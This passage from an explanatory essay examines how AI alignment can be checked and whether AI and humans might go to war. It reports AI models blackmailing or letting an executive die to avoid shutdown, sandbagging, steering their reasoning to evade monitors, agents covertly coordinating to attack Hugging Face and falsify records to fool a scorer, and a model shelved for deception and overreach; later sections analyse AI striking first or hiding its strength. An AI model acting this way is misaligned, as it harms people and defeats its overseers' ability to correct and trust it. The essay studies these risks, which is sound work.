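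OpenAI has a partial answer. In the coding tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The replays were also fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests without being aligned, and that nobody can rule out that it is faking.

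A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the institute's hacking challenges might be simulations. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, it might not attack real ones. The institute doesn't yet know whether this is the case, and it points out that other companies' models have wrongly called parts of a real network simulated before going beyond their tasks.

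PC Gamer's *Top AI firm finds that AIs will choose to merrily asphyxiate humans* describes a 2025 Anthropic study of 16 models from several companies in staged conflicts. In one scenario, a model managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down that afternoon was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to emergency services. Most of the models were willing to let him die when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his plans.

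Anthropic called the server-room scenario highly improbable, and the scenarios left the models few other ways to pursue their goals. The study therefore shows what such models can do under pressure, but not how often they would do it. However, the models were more likely to let the executive die when they believed the situation was real, the opposite of what Astra's defenders would hope. Since awareness of being tested can push results in either direction, a tester can't correct for it by a fixed amount.

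### Reading what a model writes and computes

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this reasoning and flag any harmful plans. This can reveal much more than watching actions alone. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging) may look just like one that lacks the ability, but its reasoning might show that it is failing on purpose.

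OpenAI found that this method worked less well on Astra than on earlier models. Astra usually writes shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none. It can also do much more without written reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long as before. When Astra's reasoning is longer, most of the difference from Sol disappears, though some of its explanations still leave out what influenced its answer.

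Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or subject of their reasoning and compared texts of similar length. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, which was about a historical official. Astra described a quiet room with a mug near the window and then answered correctly, so a monitor with access only to that description would have had no information about how Astra found the answer.

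OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. A strict monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempted sabotage. In one test that involved smuggling out confidential figures, Astra was even easier to catch than Sol: it put the figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol hid them in acrostics and picture captions.

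Sandbagging is harder to deal with because it can also spoil tests of the monitors. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing so on safety tasks it didn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion, not a finding. The usual way to check it would be to read Astra's reasoning.

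Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the many numbers it calculates, layer by layer, to produce each word. They can record the activations while a model gives true and false answers, find a pattern that distinguishes the true answers from the false ones, and look for that pattern in new cases. OpenAI says it is investigating such monitors as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

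Such a detector needs examples where somebody already knows the truth. Examples of lies are easy to produce, but nobody has a collection of models with known secret goals that arose by accident. Researchers can plant a goal in a model and practise finding it, though a goal that arose in ordinary training might look different. Reading a goal directly from a model's weights is even harder. Astra worked out that a small model had learned to play Pong, but that model was thousands of times smaller than Astra.

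Even a good detector can raise too many false alarms. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves deception, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million tasks, it would catch 90 of the 100 deceptions and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and somebody would have to check them all. Checking them is manageable before a release, when a builder can spend hours on each suspicious case, but less so once thousands of copies are running.

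### What a proof could settle

A proof could cover every situation, including those no tester had thought of. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to rule out such a proof. It concerns any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no general method can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

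If a perfect checker could tell whether any program would ever send a certain forbidden message, someone could use it to find out whether any program ever finishes. They would seal the program off so that it could not send messages, then write a new program that runs the sealed one and sends the forbidden message if the sealed one finishes. The new program would send the message only in that case, so the checker's answer would show whether the sealed program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

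Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that prints the number four and stops will clearly never send the forbidden message. Programmers can also write software in a way that makes proofs easier, and a checker can avoid mistakes by returning "unsure" when it finds no proof. A government that wanted to approve AI systems would not need to judge every possible program, because it could refuse any system whose builder offered no proof, just as building inspectors refuse a bridge without calculations.

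For today's models, the size of the task is a more serious obstacle than the theorem. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so someone could in principle try every input. But with 100,000 possible tokens, a question of 100 tokens could take 10^500 forms, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A proof would have to cover whole classes of inputs at once, and nobody knows how to do this for the behaviour of a large model. Connecting the model to tools and a growing memory makes the problem even harder.

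The builder would also have to say exactly what to prove. A statement such as "this program never writes to that file" is precise, but "this program never harms anyone" depends on what counts as harm and how the world responds to the program's actions. In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) warns that a formal description may not match reality, and that people and proof-checking software make mistakes. He cites the failed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which he blames on errors by the people who verified its software. He considers proofs useful but thinks builders will always need tests and safeguards too.

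### Whether goals survive self-modification

Even if a builder knew a system's goals at release, the builder would also need to know whether the system would have the same goals after rewriting itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves of building a successor that makes decisions in the same way, so the pattern can repeat like tiles across a floor.

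They considered agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent runs into trouble as follows:

1. The parent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system of logic, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic.
3. The parent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general reason to trust it. It must prove that any action is safe if the logic can prove it safe.
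4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent logic of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.
5. The parent can therefore trust the successor only with actions that it has already proved safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is surprising because the statement in step 4 causes a problem even though it sounds harmless. Let S be any statement, and suppose the logic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". We can construct a sentence C that amounts to "if C is provable, then S is true". If C were provable, the logic could prove that C is provable, and combining this with C would prove S. By the supposition, S would then be true. So if C is provable, S is true, which is what C means. The logic can carry out this reasoning itself,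 so it can prove C, and therefore S. A logic that could prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for every S could therefore prove anything, including that a harmful action was safe.

The parent could get around the obstacle by using a stronger logic that assumes its successor's logic is reliable. But each successor would then have to use a weaker logic than its parent's. A parent that started with ten levels of trust would run out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several ways to avoid this decline but did not find a fully satisfactory one.

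Bukatin thinks researchers have paid too much attention to the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. He sees the theorem as one more reason that proofs can never give complete certainty in practice, and he would look for ways to make dangerous changes less likely. A system could run each new part slowly at first, try it in a few copies, and keep some older copies unchanged. He accepts that testing may come too late if a new version is already much more intelligent than the systems around it. He also doubts that a superintelligence would keep rules that served only people, so he would rather aim for broader principles that protected people along with others.

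Löb's theorem doesn't prevent today's agents from changing themselves, because they don't need a proof before they make a change. They might change with no guarantee that their goals will survive. If each change had a 99 per cent chance of preserving a goal, the goal would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 changes. At 99.9 per cent, the chance would be 90 per cent. An agent could reduce slow drift by comparing each new version with the original instead of only with the last one, since many differences too small to notice can add up to a large one.

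An exact copy of a model has the same weights but can still behave differently. In Palisade's tests, copies of one Qwen model often refused a task that their parent had carried out. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and surroundings, and on the other agents it meets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

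The agents were mostly trying to pass their tests. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the problems had no legitimate solution. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

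Some agents ruined their own chances in order to get information for the others, although nobody had told them to care about one another. People who expect AI to seek access and resources for almost any goal could have predicted the stolen logins, but a survival instinct would not explain these sacrifices. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain situations, but the investigators did not examine whether this training caused the behavior. If it did, the agents applied what they had learned in a situation where OpenAI did not want them to.

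According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group. Over 90 per cent of those active on the message board during the attack took part. At least one refused because it considered the plan malicious, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* praised that refusal. The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions to deceive the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

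Much of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which they made little effort to disguise. But three investigators needed six days at OpenAI, some 1,300 transcripts and about $400,000 worth of computing to interpret it. They had to leave most of the reading to copies of Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that Sol had misled them. They also could not question the unreleased model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, none of which was about how the behaviour had arisen in training.

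OpenAI did not foresee the attack and, according to Fortune (2026), did not learn of it until a week later. It also surprised one of the investigators (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Yet there had been signs, as agents had been using secret message boards during training since May. When OpenAI later built a test with a forbidden shortcut next to a very hard problem, Sol attacked the shortcut more than half the time. A similar test in June might well have given a warning, but nobody had thought of it.

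Better tests would not entirely solve the problem, because the attack happened during a test. A builder who wants to know how a system behaves when it can reach other people's computers must either give it that access or simulate the access convincingly. If the system is very capable, the tests themselves may be dangerous.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, tests worked much more as people would hope. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

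This is good evidence against the strongest version of premise 3, because OpenAI learned something important about the model's behavior before the release and acted on it. But the tests revealed tendencies, such as exceeding instructions, not a final goal. OpenAI also had an earlier model for comparison. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the new model did worse in two safety evaluations, but nobody has named them, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was. Catching one problem also doesn't show how many others the tests missed.

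NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less inclined than its predecessor to give up when a task became hard, an improvement that may be relevant. An agent that rarely gives up will spend more time looking for ways round an obstacle, including forbidden ones. Investigators described the main model in the July attack as highly persistent. Two cases are too few to establish a connection, but a builder who rewards persistence should probably also test for overreach.

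The decision also shows that one version's good test results may be weak evidence about the next. Only weeks before, GPT-6 Astra had done better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but OpenAI then found that Astra's successor was less honest. An AI that modified itself could also become less honest, and there might be nobody to compare the versions.

### When the builder is unknown

All these checks depend on the builder carrying them out and publishing the results, and somebody who releases an independent AI anonymously may do neither. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after an AI misbehaves, METR thinks investigators need to establish which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. METR also thinks they should try to trace the behaviour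 to particular training runs. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months even with the developer's help.

| Way of checking | What a known builder can supply | What outsiders have if the builder is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at how the system learned | Training records and rewards | Perhaps the name of the open-weight model it uses |
| Testing behaviour | Thousands of controlled runs and earlier versions for comparison | What it does in public, unless someone captures a copy |
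| Reading its reasoning | Complete records | Whatever remains on a captured machine |
| Reading its activations | The weights and time to study them | The weights of a captured copy, if it runs its own model |
| Checking whether its goals have changed | Every version in order | The versions that somebody happens to find |

If the system runs on a familiar open-weight model, outsiders can at least test that model. But the builder may have trained the model further, and the system's instructions and memory could give it a purpose the original model lacked. Whoever starts one of Conway Research's automatons could publish its genesis prompt or hide the prompt in a sealed processor like those at Spore.fun.

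Researchers could learn much more from a captured copy, because they could run it repeatedly in a closed network and read its instructions. But they could be confident in the results only for that copy, since others might have different memories. The captured copy might also infer from the disappearance of its customers that it was probably being tested.

Without a copy of the system, people would have to judge it by its conduct. Complaints would be a reliable measure of serious harm only if every victim noticed the harm, knew which system had caused it and found somebody to tell. If those conditions held and none of 3,000 customers had complained, the rule of three would suggest that the rate of serious harm was below 1 in 1,000.

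## Would mutual fear lead to war?

People who can judge an AI only by its conduct may have to decide whether to attack it before they know what it wants. The AI may be just as unsure about them. In Premise 5, this mutual fear leads to war, but fear alone does not explain why either side would start a war that both expect to be damaging. Researchers have long studied the same puzzle in wars between states, and a few have begun to apply their answers to AI.

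### Striking first out of fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who both wanted peace could still end up attacking each other. His main concern was nuclear war, but his simplest example was a burglary. A householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think that.

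In the version of the paper that appears in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) uses the following payoffs for each side.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 1 | −0.5 |
| This side strikes | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, since even a successful surprise attack is worth only half as much. A side that was sure of the other's restraint would therefore wait. Suppose instead that it sees a probability *s* that the other will strike. Its expected payoffs are:

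Waiting: (1 − *s*) − 0.5*s*

Striking: 0.5 × (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4. If *s* is 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2. The two are equal at 50 per cent, and striking first is better at any higher level of suspicion.

The threshold depends on the harm from attacking a side that would have stayed peaceful, *C*, and the extra harm from waiting when the other side does attack, *L*. Striking first is the better choice once *s* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). In the table, *C* and *L* are both 0.5. People who thought an AI's first strike could kill everyone might set *L* at 99 times *C*, which would give them reason to attack at a suspicion of just over 1 per cent. But *L* includes only the harm that striking first would prevent. If an AI had copies on thousands of machines and an attack would stop only a few of them, *L* might be small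 however dangerous the AI was.

Schelling found that between players who calculate, each side's fear does not keep increasing the other's without limit, provided each knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason, perhaps through madness or a false alarm. Fear of the other's fear adds no risk of war until one side's chance of such an attack passes a threshold, above which war is certain. Suppose that chance is 20 per cent for each side. Neither has enough reason to strike first, both can work this out, and both wait. War still breaks out 36 per cent of the time, but only because of the original risks. If one side's chance rises to 60 per cent, the other should strike, and the first side knows this and strikes as well.

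Nervous players behave differently, because each becomes more likely to strike as the other does. Suppose each side's chance of striking is 5 per cent plus 80 per cent of the chance it sees in the other. Each increase then causes a smaller one on the other side, until both settle at 25 per cent. If each side instead added 95 per cent of the other's chance, both would climb to 100 per cent. An AI might calculate more coolly than a frightened government, but Schelling's calmer result also requires each side to know the other's basic chance of attacking, and nobody could give that figure for an AI whose builder is unknown.

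Schelling recommends that each side make itself less able to surprise the other, even at its own expense. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, so that each side does better to strike if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is above 10 per cent. If warning systems foiled half of these attacks, leaving both sides with 0 each time, the threshold would rise to 55 per cent. People could likewise promise to give an AI notice before they tried to shut it down. That would make a peaceful AI less likely to strike first, but it would give a hostile one time to copy itself elsewhere.

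### Why a deal usually beats a war

Schelling's players can only strike or wait. Real adversaries can also bargain, and most disputes end without fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, analyses conflict with AI using the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides, A and B, are in dispute over resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything that is left after the war has destroyed a share *d*. A can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both prefer peace if A's share, *x*, lies within this range:

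*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If A has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, any deal that gives A a share between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than fighting. If A's chance is only 30 per cent, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.44. The width of the range always equals the fraction of resources that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. When a war happens, something must have prevented the two sides from finding such a deal or from trusting each other to keep it.

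Goldstein applies the model to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with people's. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. He does not assume that AIs would need their own government to fight a war. They might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, pool their money in cryptocurrency and eventually pay for their own protection. Most wars today are civil wars, and he thinks a weak state would be especially vulnerable to one involving AI.

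### What the two sides could not tell each other

A deal is possible only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and an AI puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent. It would then demand at least 48 per cent of the resources. If people put the AI's chance at only 20 per cent, they would expect to get 64 per cent by fighting and would offer the AI at most 36 per cent. If *d* is the fraction of resources a war would destroy, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds people's estimate by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points in this example. If war would destroy half of the resources, no disagreement would be large enough to rule out a deal.

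Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large disagreements. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a war. People and AI have never fought a war, and the weapons might be unfamiliar. For example, poison gas and germs would do nothing to a computer program. People who think of AI only as an obedient tool may also be overconfident, assuming they would certainly win and seeing no need to bargain.

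Two sides can be uncertain without disagreeing. For example, two people who have never seen a coin before may both guess that it lands heads half the time. But Goldstein expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently, and both sides would have reason to bluff. Proving its strength may also weaken an AI. If it had found an unknown flaw in a power grid's software, it could prove its strength by describing the flaw, but people would then repair it. An AI could also understate its strength by doing badly on tests on purpose, which would make people think they were safer than they were.

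Motives may be even harder to prove than abilities. If an AI wanted only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, people could let it do so and avoid a war. But if it told them this, they would have trouble believing it, because a hostile AI that wanted time to prepare would say the same thing. The AI would also have trouble relying on people's promises, since a government might sincerely promise to leave it alone, but the next government might not keep that promise.

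As remedies, Goldstein proposes better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, more research on how AI systems work inside, and war games that include AI. These would mostly help people estimate an AI's strength. The AI would still need some way to judge people's strength, which they might be reluctant to reveal in detail.

### Fighting now to avoid fighting later

Even two sides that knew everything about each other might fight if one was growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI must divide resources worth 1 this decade and 1 next decade. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources in both decades, and the winner would keep the rest. People would have a 90 per cent chance of winning now but only a 10 per cent chance next decade.

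If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, they can have at most everything this decade, which is worth 1. Next decade the AI could expect 0.72 from a war, so it would leave them at most 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.28 to people, so they do better by fighting now.

| Outcome | People's total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Peace, with the best terms people can get next decade | 1.28 | 0.72 |
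| Peace, if the AI could bind itself to leave people 0.60 next decade | 1.60 | 0.40 |

The deal in the last row would be better for both sides than war. But next decade the AI would have to accept 0.40 when it could expect 0.72 by fighting, and nobody could make it keep its promise. This commitment problem leads to a preventive war even though neither side has misunderstood anything. If people's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50 per cent, they could get up to 0.6 next decade and 1.6 in total, and they might wait.

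Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to become stronger. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from building a bomb. That attack did not start a general war, so a preventive strike can stay limited.

Goldstein thinks AI could shift the balance of power unusually fast, because more computing power and data make models more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may improve itself. He cites later work by Fearon to argue that gradual shifts are less dangerous, since the two sides can keep adjusting their deal. A compromise can also shift the balance of power. An AI allowed to improve itself a little would be somewhat stronger in the next round of bargaining, and one that accepted an off switch would be much weaker. Two countries that want the same high ground have this problem too, because whoever gets it gains an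 advantage in the next dispute. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI improves and the use of AI to improve AI.

The preventive motive is probably the best argument for premise 5, because it doesn't depend on anyone being malicious or making a mistake. But people would have to notice the AI while they could still beat it, and an AI that is gaining power has reason to look harmless until they no longer can. Goldstein adds that the AI might foresee a preventive attack and strike first, but an AI with a 10 per cent chance of winning would surely rather hide.

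An early attack on an AI might also fall far short of a war. If an independent AI ran on one rented server, the host could shut it down by closing its account. In the bargaining model, this counts as fighting because people have taken everything by force. Closing the account destroys almost nothing, so there is almost no room for a deal that both sides would prefer. The model therefore predicts that people will often shut down weak AIs that might become strong. A war could follow only if the AI were able to survive the first attempt.

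If a war did start, both sides might want to limit it. In an example from Goldstein, total war is worth 0.1 to each side and limited war 0.4. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Schelling argued that enemies often coordinate on obvious boundaries, such as a river or the distinction between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Many such boundaries would mean little to an AI. It might have no civilians or cities of its own, so the two sides couldn't agree to spare each other's, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

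Goldstein's proposals for such boundaries are rather speculative. One is to give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Another adapts a 1955 suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard that nuclear powers publish price lists for the destruction of cities. In Goldstein's version, each human city might be matched with a group of AI computers. Such a list might deter an AI that depended on those computers, but not one that kept copies of itself elsewhere.

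### Would rights for AI make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law makes conflict more likely by treating AIs as property. A company may delete or retrain its AI whenever it likes. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company will want the replacement. The old AI then has reason to resist, and governments would probably help the company overcome it. An AI that expects this has reason to disempower everyone who might help the company.

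Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the AI | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

In Schelling's game, a side that trusts the other will wait, but in Salib and Goldstein's, each side does better by attacking even if it is certain that the other is peaceful, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get only 1,000 each. The result depends on the assumption that a successful attacker gains more than it would from peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

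They doubt that threats of punishment would help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose. They also do not think a right not to be deleted is enough on its own, because companies could leave an AI running and still make it work for them almost all the time. For an AI to accept this arrangement, it must get more than 1,000, its payoff from mutual war. People must also keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 between them. The law can transfer enough to the AI if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but no transfer will work if it yields 3,999. People might also withdraw the right later, since they lose something by keeping it.

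Instead, Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. Courts could enforce small contracts, though not a contract not to go to war, because the winner could destroy the court along with the loser. In a small contract, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time to use for its own purposes. If each side gained 3 from every trade, each would have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, so peaceful trade would be worth more than a successful attack.

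That calculation gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counted for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would still be better. A 0.1 per cent chance of the relationship ending after each trade would have the same effect.

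Trade also leaves some of the fear in place. Suppose continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that expects an attack should still attack, because it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade. By the same reasoning as in Schelling's game, attacking is the better choice once a side puts the chance of being attacked above 50 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. Contract rights would still be a considerable improvement, because without them both sides always attack, while with them each side attacks only if it is suspicious enough.

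Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they fought each other in 1914, so trade is not enough by itself to prevent war. All these cases also involve people who needed much the same things.

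A more serious objection is that nobody could enforce a contract against an AI that had become stronger than the courts. It might keep its promises while it was weak, use its earnings to buy more chips, and break its promises once it no longer had to keep them. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power and accept that a much stronger one might need nothing from people. That limit makes their proposal harder to combine with the concern about shifts in power. In the two-decade example, people would wait if they expected to gain more than 0.16 from trade over the whole period. But if the same trade strengthened the AI, they would have more to fear from it in the second decade.

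The gains from trade could also shrink. Salib and Goldstein reply that people might still have useful work even if AI became better at every task. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research and can repair a server in ten minutes, while a person takes an hour. Doing the repair itself would cost the AI about $167 in lost research income, so it would do better to pay the person $30. This argument from comparative advantage depends on the AI's time being scarce. If the AI could add a robot that did the repair for $2, it would not pay a person more than that, which is too little to live on. Salib and Goldstein claim only that trade could remain worthwhile for much longer than many people expect.

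It would be odd to give these rights to an independent AI, since it would have no owner to be protected from. It could still benefit from being able to sue a dishonest host, so it might have less reason to hide. But the host or the police would need a good reason to shut down an AI that had legal rights, even if nobody knew who had built it or why. Governments could require registration and inspection in exchange for the rights, but an AI with something to hide would probably not register.

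### Reasons to expect no war

Conflicts of interest are extremely common in nature, but wars of extermination are not. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone. People protect bees despite their stings because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer who sees a jellyfish usually swims around it. People hardly think about plankton. By analogy, an AI whose goals differed from ours might cooperate with us, keep out of our way or ignore us.

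Greater ability would not necessarily make an attack more likely. A more capable AI could fight more effectively, but it could also find another source of energy or offer people a better bargain. Its choice would depend on whether attacking took fewer resources than the alternatives. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish if they spent enough money, but they would rather spend it on other things. Weaker opponents can also drain a stronger one's resources in a long war, as guerrillas have often done.

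These are good reasons to reject the idea that conflicting goals lead automatically to war, but they don't show how likely war is. Species that live in peace largely want different things, so our relations with plankton are a poor guide to how an AI would treat rivals for the same electricity. The examples also come from species that have survived living alongside people, which leaves out the many large animals that died out after human hunters reached their lands.

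Avoidance also takes room. Swimmers and jellyfish live in different places, but an independent AI would probably live on rented servers and compete with people for power and chips. It could reduce conflict by paying its bills, staying small and leaving people's property alone. But if its goal was to grow without limit, it would eventually need resources that somebody else was using.

An AI's dependence on people for electricity and repairs is a better reason to expect peace, at least for some time. Suppose it had an even chance of winning a war, but winning would lose it nine tenths of the prize because nobody was left to run the power stations. Fighting would then be worth only 5% of the prize to it, so it should accept almost any deal. But if people's own losses would be small, they might still want to attack before the AI learned to run power stations with robots.

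An AI that was indifferent to people would not set out to start a war, but it could still harm them. Loggers have destroyed the homes of many forest animals without hostility, and an AI might likewise use up water or heat the air without caring how that affected us. People would presumably resist once they noticed, and a conflict could begin that neither side had planned. If the AI did nothing except run dull websites, however, premise 4 would be false and the question of war would not arise.

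The likelihood of war therefore depends on the kind of AI. The danger seems greatest if an AI has lasting goals that need many resources, if people can see it growing stronger, and if it can survive a first attack but not yet win easily. A weak AI would probably lose quickly, and an overwhelmingly strong one might win without a real war.

### AI against AI

AIs could also come into conflict with each other. Salib and Goldstein note that two groups of people with conflicting interests could each build an AI that served them faithfully, and the AIs would then be in conflict even though both were well aligned. Exact copies with the same goal might act as one side, but systems with different goals could have as much reason to fear each other as people. Claude agents with conflicting office tasks have already released self-replicating programs against one another.

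Rival AIs might make people safer. Schelling observed that twenty attackers can fail to overpower a man with six bullets if they can't agree on who will go first, and Goldstein suggests building AIs with varied designs so that they would struggle to act together. An AI that helped others overthrow people would then have to live with allies that had just shown how they treat a weaker partner. But varied designs don't guarantee safety, since about 700 agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. A war between AIs could also badly hurt people, even if neither side had a quarrel with them, because both sides might attack power grids and data centres that people use.

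### States that fear each other's AI

A government could start a preventive war over a rival's AI, even an entirely obedient one, if it expected the AI to give the rival a permanent military advantage. It would then be in the same position as the people in the two-decade example. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed that states rely on a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain complete dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres, which might persuade every state to hold back.

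The proposal borrows its name from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but nobody has agreed on how capable an AI project must be before it justifies sabotage. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one, and the other side might treat sabotage as the start of a larger war. In Schelling's terms, people with more to lose from waiting will strike on less suspicion, so deterrence works best when both sides can tell an ordinary project from a threatening one.

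Accidents add to the danger. Schelling thought that false alarms and errors of judgement were more likely to cause a war during a crisis, when forces on both sides were ready to act quickly. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might reasonably take this for the start of an American attack. Under the payoffs in Schelling's table, they would do better to strike first if they thought a larger attack was 60 per cent likely, but to wait if a prompt and believable explanation reduced that figure to 30 per cent.

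In September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which could be used to give such an explanation. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called an AI dialogue in its statement, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help most when one side had made an honest mistake and the other was willing to believe the explanation. It would help much less if a government correctly believed its rival was about to become far stronger, because an explanation would not change the balance of power.
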